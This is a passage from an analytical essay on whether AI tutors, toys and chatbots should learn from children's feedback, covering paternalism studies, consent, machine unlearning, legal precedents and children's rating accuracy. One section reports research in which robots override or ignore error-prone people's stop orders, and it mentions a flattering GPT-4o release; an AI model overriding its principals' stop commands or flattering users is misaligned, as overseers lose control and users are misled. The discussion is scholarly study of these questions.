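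Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate standards for it that none of them could reasonably reject. Where people have not reached agreement, developers could use the terms that bargaining would probably have produced. The researchers also suggest that, for judgments about harm, developers might choose raters from the people the harm would affect most directly, which for a children's tutor would include children. Adults can explain to a group of twelve-year-olds what a standard means and what it will change more easily than they can explain the same things about a thumbs-down button.

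Role norms are often too vague to settle a case. "Help her learn without doing the work for her" doesn't determine whether a tutor should give her the answer at half past ten on a school night. Good tutors would disagree, and raters would fill the gap with their own opinions. Roles also blur when the same chatbot is a maths tutor at seven o'clock and a confidant at nine. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix their standard when developers collect the ratings. Children change quickly, so a program that suited a nine-year-old may well patronise her at twelve. Still, parents, teachers and older children can read a written standard and object to it before anyone uses the program, which they can't do with a table of learned values.

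### Restricting choices and changing wishes

A program with any of these targets could withhold the answer, or it could get the girl to want the hint. Doepke and Zilibotti (2017), in *Parenting with Style*, built an economic model of parents around this difference. Leaving out its terms for income and luck, a parent in the model tries to make the following as large as possible:

U(c | a) − e(X, a′) + δ · w(X, a′)

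The first term is what the parent gets from consumption, c, given the parent's own preferences, a. The parent chooses both X, the set of choices open to the child, and a′, the preferences the child acquires, which takes effort, e. The last term, w, weighted by δ, is what the parent gets from how the child's life goes. It combines concern for the child's happiness as the child experiences it with the parent's own opinion of how the child should live.

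Permissive parents leave both the child's choices and preferences alone. Authoritarian parents restrict the choices (X), and authoritative parents shape the preferences (a′). Doepke and Zilibotti adapt these terms from developmental psychology. In their model, restricting choices can stop children from discovering what they are good at, while shaping preferences lowers the child's welfare and may take a lot of effort. In a presentation of the work, they call shaping preferences "persuasion" and restricting choices "coercion".

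A tutoring program that withholds answers is mildly authoritarian in this sense, and one that praises effort until the girl prefers to work things out alone is authoritative. She can see the restriction, and it ends when she shuts the laptop, but a changed preference stays with her and she may not notice it. Changing her preferences also makes her feedback an unreliable check on the program, because if it has taught her to like hints, she will give them a thumbs-up whether or not they help. Good teachers shape preferences too, so these problems are hardly a reason to forbid the practice. But a company that does it needs evidence besides her ratings that it helps her.

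### Adults disagree, and project

Adults don't agree on what is good for children. Doepke and Zilibotti used a survey that asked people in rich countries to pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. They classed 27 per cent of the 66,632 respondents as authoritarian for choosing obedience, 30 per cent as authoritative for choosing hard work but not obedience, and 34 per cent as permissive for choosing independence or imagination but neither of the other two. The remaining 9 per cent fitted no category.

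Across countries and survey rounds, the share of authoritative parents rose with pay inequality (a correlation of 0.72) and the share of permissive parents fell (−0.63). Doepke and Zilibotti attribute this to parents pushing harder where failure has worse consequences. If so, parents disagree partly because their circumstances differ, and a Swedish parent and an American parent could both be right about their own children.

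Opinion also changes over time. Doepke and Zilibotti cite a historian who examined 200 pieces of child-rearing advice from before 1770 and found that all but three recommended that fathers beat their children. In the late 1960s nearly all Americans approved of spanking, whereas almost half of the highly educated now disapprove. A reward model trained on American adults' judgments in 1968 would probably have scored spanking favorably.

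A defender of paternalistic targets can restrict them to matters on which adults mostly agree, such as learning to read, and leave the rest to families. This is reasonable, but it covers only part of what a tutor or companion toy does. Some adult's opinion decides the rest, and experiments provide evidence about where such opinions come from.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, recruited 303 people in Cologne to decide which options a stranger would have. One menu offered €15 in six months, or €2 now and €12 in six months, or €4 now and €2 in six months. Participants could remove one or two of the three options. Instead of removing an option, they could leave it in place and advise against it. Their own pay did not depend on what they removed.

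Across four such menus, participants removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 38 per cent of participants never removed anything. Most restrictions were well meant, since participants who had removed something rated the smaller menu as better for the stranger 65 per cent of the time and as worse 26 per cent. Delaying all the payments by a week, which removes the temptation of immediate cash, did not make participants intervene less, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

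Participants had made similar choices for themselves online three to six days earlier, and those who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on strangers. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish this projection of ideals from the projection of mistakes, in which people protect others from mistakes they make themselves. A mother who practised her scales every day and now insists that her son do the same would be projecting her ideals, as the participants did, whereas a father who regrets the evenings he wasted on television and bans it at home would be projecting his mistakes. The participants also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they did, and Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were misguided even by the participants' own aims.

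Everyone in the experiment was an adult, and the decisions were about money. Parents know their children far better than these participants knew the strangers, and children may need more protection, so the size of the effect could be quite different when parents decide for children. But participants did respond to information about the strangers, imposing more patience on impatient people who said they regretted their choices than on those who were happy with them. This suggests that an adult who sets a child's target should have plenty of evidence about that child, including what she likes and dislikes.

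### A company is not a parent

Parents' authority over their children comes with obligations. Noggle (2002), in *Special Agents*, observes that the parent–child relationship would count as oppression if adults had to live under it, and begins his account with the parents' duty to promote the child's interests and protect her rights. Vallentyne (2003), in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*, argues that people may hold child-rearing rights only if it is in the child's best interest that they do. A toy company has usually accepted no such condition and has never met the child. Schapiro's argument doesn't help the company either, because she first asks why adults in general have authority over children and leaves open how adults should divide it.

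One reply is that parents can delegate, as they do to schools. Privacy law often requires a parent's consent before a company collects a young child's data, but a parent who consents has not told the company what its program should aim at. A school that buys a tutoring program and sets the goals itself comes closer to delegation.

The other reply is that a company can't avoid choosing a target. Training a toy on smiles is as much a choice as training it on quiz results, and it also needs a justification. This is correct, but it doesn't entitle the company to define a child's interests alone. If its income depends on hours of use, it has a motive to count an hour with its product as an hour of well-being, and parents can challenge that only if they can read the definition.

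## The case for keeping children's reactions out of training

Many children's-rights groups and scholars of children's data oppose training AI systems on children's reactions at all, whatever goal the training serves. They would object even if a company wrote a sensible definition of a child's interests, let parents read it, and then recorded every child who used its toy in order to train the AI to serve those interests.

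Few of those who make this case want a total ban. In CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a joint statement of July 2026, more than 100 organisations ask governments to stop companies from training on children's voices, biometric data or behaviour unless the training is strictly necessary and they have explicit, free and informed consent. Necessity is much harder to establish than consent, because a talking toy bear can talk without training on anyone's reactions to it. The Center for Digital Democracy (2024) and allied groups told the US Federal Trade Commission that the essential functions of a children's service include security but not training models, and that a parent's consent can't make unnecessary data collection acceptable.

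Simone van der Hof, a law professor at Leiden, comes closest to rejecting all use of data on children's behaviour. In *Protect kids online, but don’t deprive them of their rights and freedoms*, van der Hof proposes that apps stop observing and analysing children's behaviour by default, or anonymise the data immediately. Parental consent would then be unnecessary.

### Who could agree to it

European law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *I Agree. . . Or Do I?*, Van der Hof (2017) thinks children of 12, or even younger, might competently decide whether to sign up for an app if they knew what was at stake, because the decision is a fairly calm one. She therefore doesn't treat immaturity as the main obstacle. But children usually don't know what is at stake, and she cites a study of Dutch, Greek and Polish teenagers in which most had never heard of online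 profiling. Training is harder to explain than profiling, and the company may not know what it will use a model for in five years.

The usual remedy is to ask a parent for consent, but *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) argues that companies now do far more with personal data than a parent can understand or meaningfully agree to. Van der Hof adds that privacy terms are vague and mostly take-it-or-leave-it.

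Parents can also see the terms too late. Josh Golin, a campaigner and one of 13 specialists interviewed for McStay and Rosner's *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (2021), pointed out that parents often see them when they download the app, after they have bought the toy and the child is excited about it. McStay and Rosner recommend a notice on the box, which 30 per cent of the 1,000 British parents they surveyed ranked as the most important of seven ways to inform them. Parents could then read the notice before buying the toy, though they might understand no more than before.

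Requiring parental consent also reduces older children's privacy. A fifteen-year-old would need her mother's permission before asking a chatbot about an argument between them. Van der Hof argues that children want some privacy from their parents well before their teens, and that requiring a parent's approval for every service encourages surveillance.

If parents hold their authority for the child's sake, as Vallentyne argued, it gives them much less standing to agree to something that benefits only a company than to agree to surgery for their child. Few people think parents' consent to surgery is meaningless, even when the parents barely understand the operation, but the surgeon has a duty to the child and the operation is meant to help the child.

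### Cameras and microphones

A toy that learns from frowns needs a camera pointed at the child, which collects far more data than a thumbs-down button. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that AI toys collect voice recordings, transcripts and children's emotional tone, even in bedrooms. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from a children's advocacy group, warns that the toys may also record visiting friends whose parents never agreed to it, or film a child getting dressed.

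Reading children's emotions more accurately requires collecting more data about them. McStay and Rosner note that software is especially poor at reading children's faces, partly because children are still learning to express emotion. Jag Minhas, who works for an emotion-sensing company, told them that confident detection would probably need several kinds of signal at once. A company that records only faces may therefore train its AI on misread emotions, but adding voice and heart rate would intrude further on children's privacy. Minhas said his company would probably avoid building its technology into objects meant for children.

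In the survey, 48 per cent of parents were uncomfortable with connected toys that process children's emotions, and 30 per cent were comfortable. When McStay and Rosner asked about a wristband that would report the child's mood to the parent, 43 per cent were comfortable and 37 per cent were not. Parents may therefore object less to the measuring than to who receives the results. Eighty per cent said they would worry about who had access to a wristband's data. McStay and Rosner didn't explain to parents how unreliable the technology is, so these answers are a rough guide at best.

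None of this applies to feedback given by pressing a button. Typed messages are a harder case because they can be very private, even though they need no camera. UNICEF Canada (2026) reports an estimate that more than 2 million children across ten countries, or one in ten, turn to AI for advice about their worries. If a girl types "that didn't help", her complaint is useful for training only alongside what she asked and what the chatbot answered, so a company that wants to use it also has to store what she confided.

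### Who gains from the training

The ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which several UN bodies signed, counts training on children's data without consent as a form of commercial exploitation. Fairplay warns that toy companies can use what children confide to make their products more lifelike and addictive, and then to sell the children things. Industry specialist Ben Bland told McStay and Rosner that an emotion-analytics company that focused its research on children would have "a huge advantage in the market" for toys. Golin said that keeping recordings to improve a toy doesn't benefit the child or the parent at all.

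Golin's claim is too strong for a toy that adapts to its owner, but it is plausible when a company pools many children's feedback to train a model. A six-year-old's ratings might shape a model that the company releases when she is eight and has lost interest in the toy. Younger children may benefit from that model, and the company can charge their parents for it.

Medical research also asks children to help later patients, but an ethics committee normally reviews the study first, and a family can leave it. 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects* repeats a UN advisory body's 2024 conclusion that nobody should use children as subjects for AI experimentation. Academic researchers are not always more careful than companies. Oxford CCAI's *Roundtable at 5Rights IGF Panel* describes a review of a decade of AI systems that researchers had designed for children. Some of the systems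 used biometric or even genetic data, often without needing it or without the children's full consent.

This argument is mostly about the terms on which children contribute. A company could pay a few hundred families, explain what the recordings are for, and delete them on request before training begins. That would address most of the objection, and the company could still build speech recognition that works for six-year-olds.

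### Why deletion doesn't undo training

Suppose a toy dog uses the TAMER rule with α = 0.5, and the value of dancing starts at 0. A girl approves, her brother disapproves, and she approves again. The value goes to 0.5, then −0.25, then 0.375. Their mother asks the company to delete the boy's feedback. Erasing it from the log leaves the value at 0.375, although the value would have been 0.75 without his feedback.

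The company can't just add back the 0.75 that his press took off, because that gives 1.125, which is higher than any number of approvals could produce. His press also changed how far the next press moved the value. One reliable way to correct the value is to start again from 0 and apply only the girl's two presses.

Unlike a toy dog, which is easy to reset, a chatbot is very expensive to retrain from scratch. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each example changes the weights that earlier examples produced. A child's rating may also help train a reward model, which then trains the chatbot, so removing the rating's influence means changing both models.

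Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use retraining as the standard for judging other methods. Let A be the training procedure, D all the data, F the part to forget, and U the method of removing it. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F)

Training involves chance, so the definition compares the range of models that each route could produce. It is not enough for two models to agree on a list of test questions. Retraining from scratch without F meets the standard by definition, but a company could hardly afford to do that every time a parent made a request. The company could collect requests and retrain once a year, but the old model would stay in use until then.

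Machine unlearning is the name for cheaper methods that try to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model. Most of them adjust the weights to make this sum small:

J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f is low when the model no longer fits the data it should forget, and L_r is low when it still does well on everything else. Ω measures how far the weights have moved from their original values, and λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. If λ_f is too high, the model may lose abilities it should keep, while if it is too low, traces of the data remain.

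Researchers then have to check whether the method worked. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) describes membership inference, in which a tester tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. In another test, researchers teach a model invented facts, try to remove them, and look for what is left. This is a sensible test for facts, but no question to a chatbot would reveal a thumbs-down that a child once gave.

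*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested widely used methods for removing a record's influence from image and language models, and found that most failed to remove it fully when similar records stayed in the training data. Children's feedback includes many similar records, since thousands of pupils may dislike the same hint. Even a method that fully removed one child's records would leave what the model had learned from other pupils.

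Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, conclude that tests on models can't yet show that information is gone from a whole system, including its stored memories, or that it will stay gone after later updates. They also distinguish removing information from suppressing it. A chatbot that refuses to repeat what a child told it may still contain the information, and someone may be able to extract it.

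The case for keeping children's data out of training depends on what the child contributed. Models can memorise private text and reproduce it, which is a good reason to exclude children's conversations. The case is weaker for a single rating, which has almost no effect among millions. Companies can also use differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one record can change a model, although Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't remove a record when someone later asks for that.

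The difficulty of undoing training is a weak reason to exclude one child's thumbs-down, but a stronger reason to exclude the ratings of a million children, whose combined influence may be large. If a company later decides it should never have used those ratings, the only reliable remedies are to retrain the model or scrap it, as regulators have occasionally ordered.

### When the learning stays in the toy

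Most of these arguments lose their force against a toy dog that learns from a button, keeps its values in its own memory and sends nothing to anyone. The family can wipe the memory and get back the dog they bought. The company receives no data, though a more appealing dog may still sell better. Consent is also a smaller problem, because the child can see what the button does and reverse it. (Whether the dog might change what she wants is a separate worry.)

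A toy that stores conversations locally needs a more careful reset because, as Xu and colleagues point out, deleting one memory doesn't delete summaries made from it. If the dog learns from faces, the objection to recording still applies even if it discards each image after a second, because its camera captures the child and any friend who visits. A child who knows this may start to perform for the dog, as the museum visitors did for the camera.

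Few AI toys seem to be this self-contained. Sony's aibo needs a cloud subscription. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable", for reasons that go well beyond training. In its advice on such toys, the organization says that some listen all the time and that companies often share the data they collect or train models on it.

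### An objective that adults choose

A toy that learns nothing from children still has an objective that adults chose. Fairplay itself complains that AI toys come preprogrammed to keep children happy and to smooth over conflict. If the toys stopped learning from children, that objective would remain, and children would lose one of the few ways they had to change it.

Opponents of training on children's reactions can argue that a fixed objective stays the same long enough for someone else to examine it. A laboratory can buy an AI toy in June, try several hundred requests on it, and expect the toys on sale in December to behave similarly. This fits CRIN's statement, which demands that companies prove a system safe before they sell it. If the toy learns from children, the laboratory can test the learning rule on simulated children, but each household's toy will end up behaving slightly differently.

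This is a good answer for a toy with a few written rules, but much less convincing for a chatbot. Nobody can work out a chatbot's objective by inspecting its billions of weights, even if the weights are fixed. Testers can only sample its behaviour, which varies with the conversation. OpenAI's checks didn't prevent the release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, which the company began withdrawing only after people had used it.

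Companies that don't train on children's reactions still need a way to find problems after a product goes on sale, and they can use complaints. If a boy reports that his toy bear was cruel to him, an employee can read the report, change the bear and have the new version tested. The boy's reaction then affects the product through a person who can explain the change. Companies can also ask children what they think, as UNICEF's *How can generative AI better serve children’s rights?* recommends.

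A toy bear can also have settings, so a four-year-old who is tired of its singing could turn a dial to make it sing less, without the bear inferring anything from her face. But a dial only works for preferences the designers thought of, and they are unlikely to have included one for a boy who finds repeated syllables babyish.

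## The case for giving a child's feedback limited weight

Many philosophers and lawyers hold that a child's views should count, by an amount that depends on her maturity and on what is at stake. Applied to AI training, this is a middle position between obeying children's feedback and excluding it. A learning system would weight a child's feedback by her age, the subject, and how far the effects reach, because a choice that changes only her own toy matters less than one that changes a model for everybody.

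### Views that inform and views that decide

In *How Should Children Be Heard?*, Brighouse distinguishes authoritative from consultative views. A person's view is authoritative when others must take it as defining that person's interests for the purpose of a decision. For example, a shopkeeper has no business asking an adult customer to reconsider buying a bottle of water. An authoritative view can still lose, as in a referendum, where every vote is authoritative but one side is defeated. A consultative view isn't a sufficient reason to act, even if nobody else's interests are involved.

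Adults can hold both kinds of view at once. As a teacher, Brighouse treats a student's wish to learn philosophy as authoritative, but her opinion about which book to start with as consultative at best. When a child's fundamental interests are at stake, he thinks the child's view should be consultative at most, and that an adult responsible for those interests should decide. The adult has to find out what the child wants, why, and whether it would be good for the child.

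Brighouse describes a survey that asked children aged 7 to 14 in one of the most deprived parts of Britain to rank measures that might improve their lives. Making parks safe and dealing with vicious dogs and school bullies ranked high, and "more teachers and smaller classes" came last. Adults learned useful things about dogs and bullies from the survey, but Brighouse thinks a policymaker who simply followed the ranking would have failed the children. A pupil's ratings of a tutoring program probably have similar strengths and gaps. She can report that a hint confused her, but she would struggle to judge whether a month of hints taught her more than a month of answers would have.

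In *Hearing the child's voice*, Archard (2020) objects to listening to children only for what their views reveal about their interests. If a girl doesn't want an operation, her view matters because it is her body, not only because it shows the doctors she is frightened. *Balancing a Child's Best Interests and a Child's Views* accepts that children's views are not authoritative, but disputes Brighouse's claim that they have only consultative value.

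The disagreement matters in practice when a program has better information than the child. Suppose it can predict from data on thousands of similar pupils that a girl would enjoy football stories slightly more than the dragon stories she asks for. If her view matters only as information, the program can ignore it, but if Archard is right, her request is itself a reason to give her dragon stories.

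Archard also argues that crying may show a feeling but doesn't count as a view, because otherwise cats and dogs would have views too. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child is more inclusive and asks adults to respect very young children's body language and facial expressions. On Archard's account, a toy's maker can learn something about how a child feels from a smile the toy detects, but the smile has no weight as her opinion of the toy.

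### Weight that grows

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to respect the guidance parents give a child in exercising her rights, as long as it is consistent with her "evolving capacities". Adults should therefore direct her less as she becomes more able. The children's-rights scholar Laura Lundy cites the same article to argue that children may need help forming a view as well as expressing it. She also warns against using "due weight" to excuse authoritarian practices. If a nine-year-old can't explain what is wrong with a story, a program should try asking a better question before discounting her rating.

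In the English case *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a mother of five daughters challenged government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' knowledge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her. Lord Fraser, one of the judges, thought it close to absurd that a fifteen-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. He held that parents' rights over a child exist for the child's benefit, and he endorsed an earlier judge's description of them as a "dwindling right" that begins with control and "ends with little more than advice".

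Lord Scarman, another of the judges, required a child to have "sufficient understanding and intelligence to understand fully what is proposed". Doctors apply this test separately to each child and each decision, according to *Gillick competence*, guidance from the MDU, a British organisation that defends doctors. A fourteen-year-old might therefore be competent to agree to a plaster cast but not to heart surgery.

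Archard points out that *Gillick* sets a threshold a child must reach to decide for herself, whereas Article 12 of the UN Convention gives a child's views weight on a scale. He finds it unclear what effect those views have when their weight isn't enough to decide the matter. If a thirteen-year-old objects to an operation and the surgeons go ahead, the result is the same as if nobody had asked her. This is a difficulty for yes-or-no decisions, but software also makes many decisions of degree, such as how many problems to set, where even a modest weight can have a visible effect.

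### Why stage of life might matter

By the mid-teens, competence doesn't separate children from adults very well. *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) quotes a review by the psychologist David Moshman, who found that age explains surprisingly little of the variation in reasoning after 12. If competence were the only test, adults would have to let a capable fifteen-year-old run her own life, as child liberationists wanted. But education aims at much more than the competence needed to live independently, and most teenagers reach that level long before their education is complete. Franklin-Hall calls this conflict between respecting their choices and educating them well the "Dilemma of Liberal Education".

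His solution is to look at a person's life as a whole. He gives the most weight to what he calls life authorship, a person's authority over the overall direction of their life, including their work, family, projects and values. Forcing a forty-year-old back to school would interrupt a life she has already built. A fifteen-year-old hasn't built one yet, so restricting her delays her authority without denying it, as long as everyone knows she will have it in a few years. A parent may therefore be stricter with a sixteen-year-old than with a twenty-two-year-old, even if the sixteen-year-old is more mature. By the same reasoning, a tutoring program could give an adult the answer on request but withhold it from an equally capable fifteen-year-old.

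This answers the liberationist demand for one standard at every age only if the restriction is sincerely meant to benefit the young person, is likely to do so, leaves her a good range of options as an adult, and respects her deepest convictions. Adults should not restrict her where she would do better deciding for herself, even if only by learning from her mistakes. Franklin-Hall would also treat a competent teenager with a very short life expectancy as an adult sooner, because she is not at the beginning of her life.

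A company that withheld answers to keep pupils on its website longer would fail the first of these conditions. Franklin-Hall also claims that teenagers don't generally find such limits demeaning when adults apply them sincerely and judiciously. That seems plausible when a teacher knows the pupil, but less plausible when a chatbot refuses to give her an answer it has just given her older brother.

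### Dividing up one tutoring program

If a program teaches fractions to a twelve-year-old through problems set in a story, she can decide the story's theme. She knows better than anyone whether she would rather read about dragons or football, the choice affects nobody else, and she can change her mind tomorrow. None of her fundamental interests is at stake, so Brighouse's reason for making her view merely consultative doesn't apply. He also thinks that children need practice in making decisions, with adults limiting the risks, and choosing a theme gives her that practice at very little risk.

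A child's view should influence the pace of her study but not decide it. She knows whether she is lost, bored or tired, while her quiz results show how much she remembers. Suppose a program estimates from those results that she should get ten new problems a night, but she asks for two. If it gives her request a weight of 0.25, it sets 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8 problems. At 15, when she has more experience of how she studies, a weight of 0.5 would give her 6.

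Safety limits, such as what an AI system may say about self-harm, should not change at all in response to a child's ratings. One mistake could do permanent harm, and the limits have to hold even when a child wants to get past them. If thumbs-down ratings loosened the limits, the children most at risk might be the ones who removed them. A child can still complain to the company about a rule that seems too strict, such as one that bans any story in which a grandmother dies.

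A twelve-year-old learning fractions doesn't decide whether the program gives answers away, because that would largely settle whether she learns them. Brighouse's philosophy student has chosen to learn philosophy, so her teacher can overrule her choice of book to help her reach her own goal. A twelve-year-old usually hasn't chosen to learn fractions, and her school is responsible for the goal as well as the method. Her reasons should still count. If she has already solved nine problems of the same type, her teacher could let the program show her the answer to the tenth. A seventeen-year-old who can explain what she would lose by seeing a worked solution has a much stronger claim to decide, although under Franklin-Hall's argument, her teacher could still refuse.

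A child's feedback deserves less weight the more people it affects. A girl's request for dragons can settle what her own program does, but it should hardly affect a model that serves a million pupils, many of them younger than she is. A company that trains directly on everyone's thumbs-up presses still treats them as collectively authoritative, even though no single child determines the result.

### Corrections and refusals

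The weight of a child's correction depends mainly on what it is about and who is in a position to know. When a child tells the robot in the French game that the word for hand is "main", someone can check her claim, and her age is irrelevant if she is right. If she corrects the name of a dragon she invented, she is the only authority on it.

When a child says "stop," she is giving an instruction about what happens now, and a program can follow it without drawing any conclusion about the activity. Suppose a program using the TAMER rule with α = 0.5 gives fractions a value of 0.5 and counts "stop" as disapproval, scored as −1. The value falls to 0.5 + 0.5(−1 − 0.5) = −0.25, and the program may avoid fractions tomorrow, although she stopped only because dinner was ready. The program could instead end the session and leave the value at 0.5, just as TAMER leaves values unchanged when a trainer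 presses nothing.

More complex systems can also separate obeying from learning. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a result by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that people can interrupt some kinds of learning system without distorting what it eventually learns, provided they don't interrupt too often. But a toy bear that never learned from "stop" might sing every morning, and a child would have to stop it each time. After several stops, the bear could ask whether she wants less singing and learn from her answer.

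*The Off-Switch Game* is mainly about whether a machine has any reason to let a person stop it. In the model, a robot's goal is to benefit a person, but it is uncertain whether an action will do so. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait so the person can switch it off. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting, because she will stop only the actions that would harm her.

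A simplified example shows how a child's mistakes reduce the value of waiting for her decision. Suppose a robot is considering an exercise that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, a gain of 2. If she judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 1. At 20 per cent it is zero, and at 30 per cent the robot does better by ignoring her.

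Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, and derive the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is small when the person's decisions depend little on the action's value. If the robot is certain, σ² is zero, so it can only lose by waiting for someone who makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the point for a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler alone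 in a self-driving car.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from their many orders and disobeys orders that seem mistaken. The paper finds that the more error-prone the person is, the more the robot eventually outperforms one that always obeys. This advantage takes longer to appear, however, because bad orders are also poor evidence of what the person wants.

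These results are a poor guide to handling a child's refusal, though they might suggest that children's products should defer less than any others. Stopping a car in traffic can kill a toddler, while a child who stops a tutoring program loses a few minutes of practice with fractions. The models also assign value only to an action's outcome, so a child's ability to end something she dislikes has no value of its own. For Archard, her wish to stop would be a reason to do so even if she had misjudged the exercise.

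Milli and colleagues also found that when a robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A tutoring program's model might include learning and enjoyment but have no way to represent a child's headache, or a brother reading over her shoulder. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should begin by obeying every order while it checks whether its model can account for them, and keep obeying if the model can't. They conclude that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

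English medical law gives a child's refusal less protection than her consent. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) summarises the appeals of a girl with appendicitis and a boy of 17 with an injured spleen. Both were Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood transfusions and were competent under the *Gillick* test. The Court of Appeal upheld orders allowing doctors to give them blood if needed to prevent death or serious injury, and rejected any presumption in favour of a mature teenager's decision. University Hospital Southampton's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* calls it a paradox that the law grants young people the capacity to decide and then lets courts overrule them. But in 2024 the High Court upheld a 17-year-old's refusal of blood.

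For toys and tutors, a child's "no" should count for more than her "yes", the reverse of the priority in hospitals. A child who agrees to treatment gets care that doctors think she needs, and refusing it might kill her. Refusing to talk to a toy usually does her very little harm, while agreeing may give a company more of her time and data. The doctors in the 2021 cases also went to court instead of overriding their patients on their own authority, and the judges took the young people's views into account. A child gets no such hearing when a toy keeps talking because its software rates her judgement as poor.

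### Who sets the weights

The liberationists' complaint about using birthdays as cutoffs for rights also applies to the weight given to a child's feedback. Brighouse replies that a precocious child only has to wait, but a program can avoid a sudden jump by raising the weight a little each month. It can also use a different schedule for each subject, which fits the observation in *Adulthood in Law and Culture* that young people acquire different capacities at different stages.

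Age is a crude measure of maturity, as Moshman's review shows. Assessing maturity directly might be fairer, but Archard asks whether any assessment can be free of bias about class, culture and gender. For instance, a program that judged maturity by how a child writes might well favour children whose parents talk like the program's designers. A program could also weight a child's feedback by how accurate it has proved, but this works only for judgments that someone can check.

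A system that weights feedback by age has to know how old its users are, and checking identity documents or scanning faces would collect more of the data that privacy advocates don't want companies to have. But many of the weights don't depend on age. Anyone can choose a story's theme, anyone's "stop" should work, and nobody's ratings should loosen the safety limits. Age matters mostly for decisions such as pace, and a school already knows which year its pupils are in. For a toy, a parent could choose an age band that is stored only on the device. A general chatbot that people use without a school or parent must check ages, guess them, or treat adults as cautiously as children.

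The most serious objection is that whoever sets the weights has the real power. A company could give "one more story" a weight of 1 and "fewer problems" a weight of 0.01, and still truthfully advertise that it listens to children. At 0.01, the girl who asks for two problems instead of ten gets 9.92, which rounds to ten. In a simple program, publishing the weights would expose this, but a chatbot may not have a list of weights to publish.

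Outsiders can test how much a child's feedback influences a program by running two copies with the same history, changing only the feedback, and comparing how they behave. A school could do this without seeing the code. The test would expose a company that ignores children's feedback, but it can't establish how much influence that feedback should have. Schools could decide that with their pupils, as long as the company doesn't have the final say.

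Lord Fraser faced a similar problem when he ruled that doctors could give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice without her parents' consent. He set five conditions, among them that the girl understood the advice, that the doctor could not persuade her to involve her parents, and that her best interests required it. He expected the medical profession to discipline doctors who disregarded parents' wishes whenever it was convenient. But engineers who decide how much weight to give a child's view usually answer only to their employer.

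## How accurately children give feedback

How much weight a child's feedback deserves depends partly on how often it is right. Tarakli and colleagues could measure this because their French game had correct answers. Fifty-eight pupils aged 8 and 9 from two classes at one British primary school took part. The researchers excluded one pupil who scored zero on the first test, because they expected teaching to strengthen existing knowledge rather than create it. They lost others to logging errors, technical faults and mistyped ID codes, which left 53.

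These children had more preparation than a child with a new toy usually gets. A week beforehand, the robot visited their classroom and they practised using the feedback buttons by teaching it the names of fruit. Two days beforehand, their teachers gave a lesson on the material. Each child then taught the robot in one of two games, judging 15 of its answers, and practised the other game alone on a tablet. In the vocabulary game, the robot had to translate five parts of the body. In the grammar game, it had to decide whether a noun was masculine, feminine or plural from the word before it, such as "la" or "les". The children could open a hint panel before judging an answer.

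The pupils' feedback was right 89 per cent of the time for vocabulary and 74 per cent for grammar. The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The robot starts by guessing among three options, so about two thirds of its first answers are wrong, and a child who pressed "incorrect" every time would begin with a score of about 67 per cent. (That trick works less well as the robot improves.)

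The spread was also wide, at 13 percentage points for vocabulary and 29 for grammar. If 29 points is the standard deviation across children, as it appears to be, some pupils must have been wrong more often than right, because scores averaging 74 per cent couldn't vary that much if they all lay between 50 and 100. A robot taught by a pupil who was usually wrong would, on average, learn the opposite of the correct grammar.

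Judging the robot also seems to have helped the children remember French vocabulary. Two weeks later, pupils who had taught the robot vocabulary scored on average 0.90 points higher than on their first test, while those who had practised alone scored 1.70 points lower, a statistically significant difference. The difference in grammar was not significant, although the paper's abstract and conclusion describe grammar as the greater success. Individual pupils varied by four or five points around these averages, so the vocabulary result is a poor guide to what any one child would gain.

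Pupils who knew least at the start improved most immediately after teaching the robot. Their median vocabulary gain was 4 points, compared with 0 for the others. Part of this difference must be because the others had less room to improve, though there was no such gap among pupils who practised alone.

### What an error rate does to a robot

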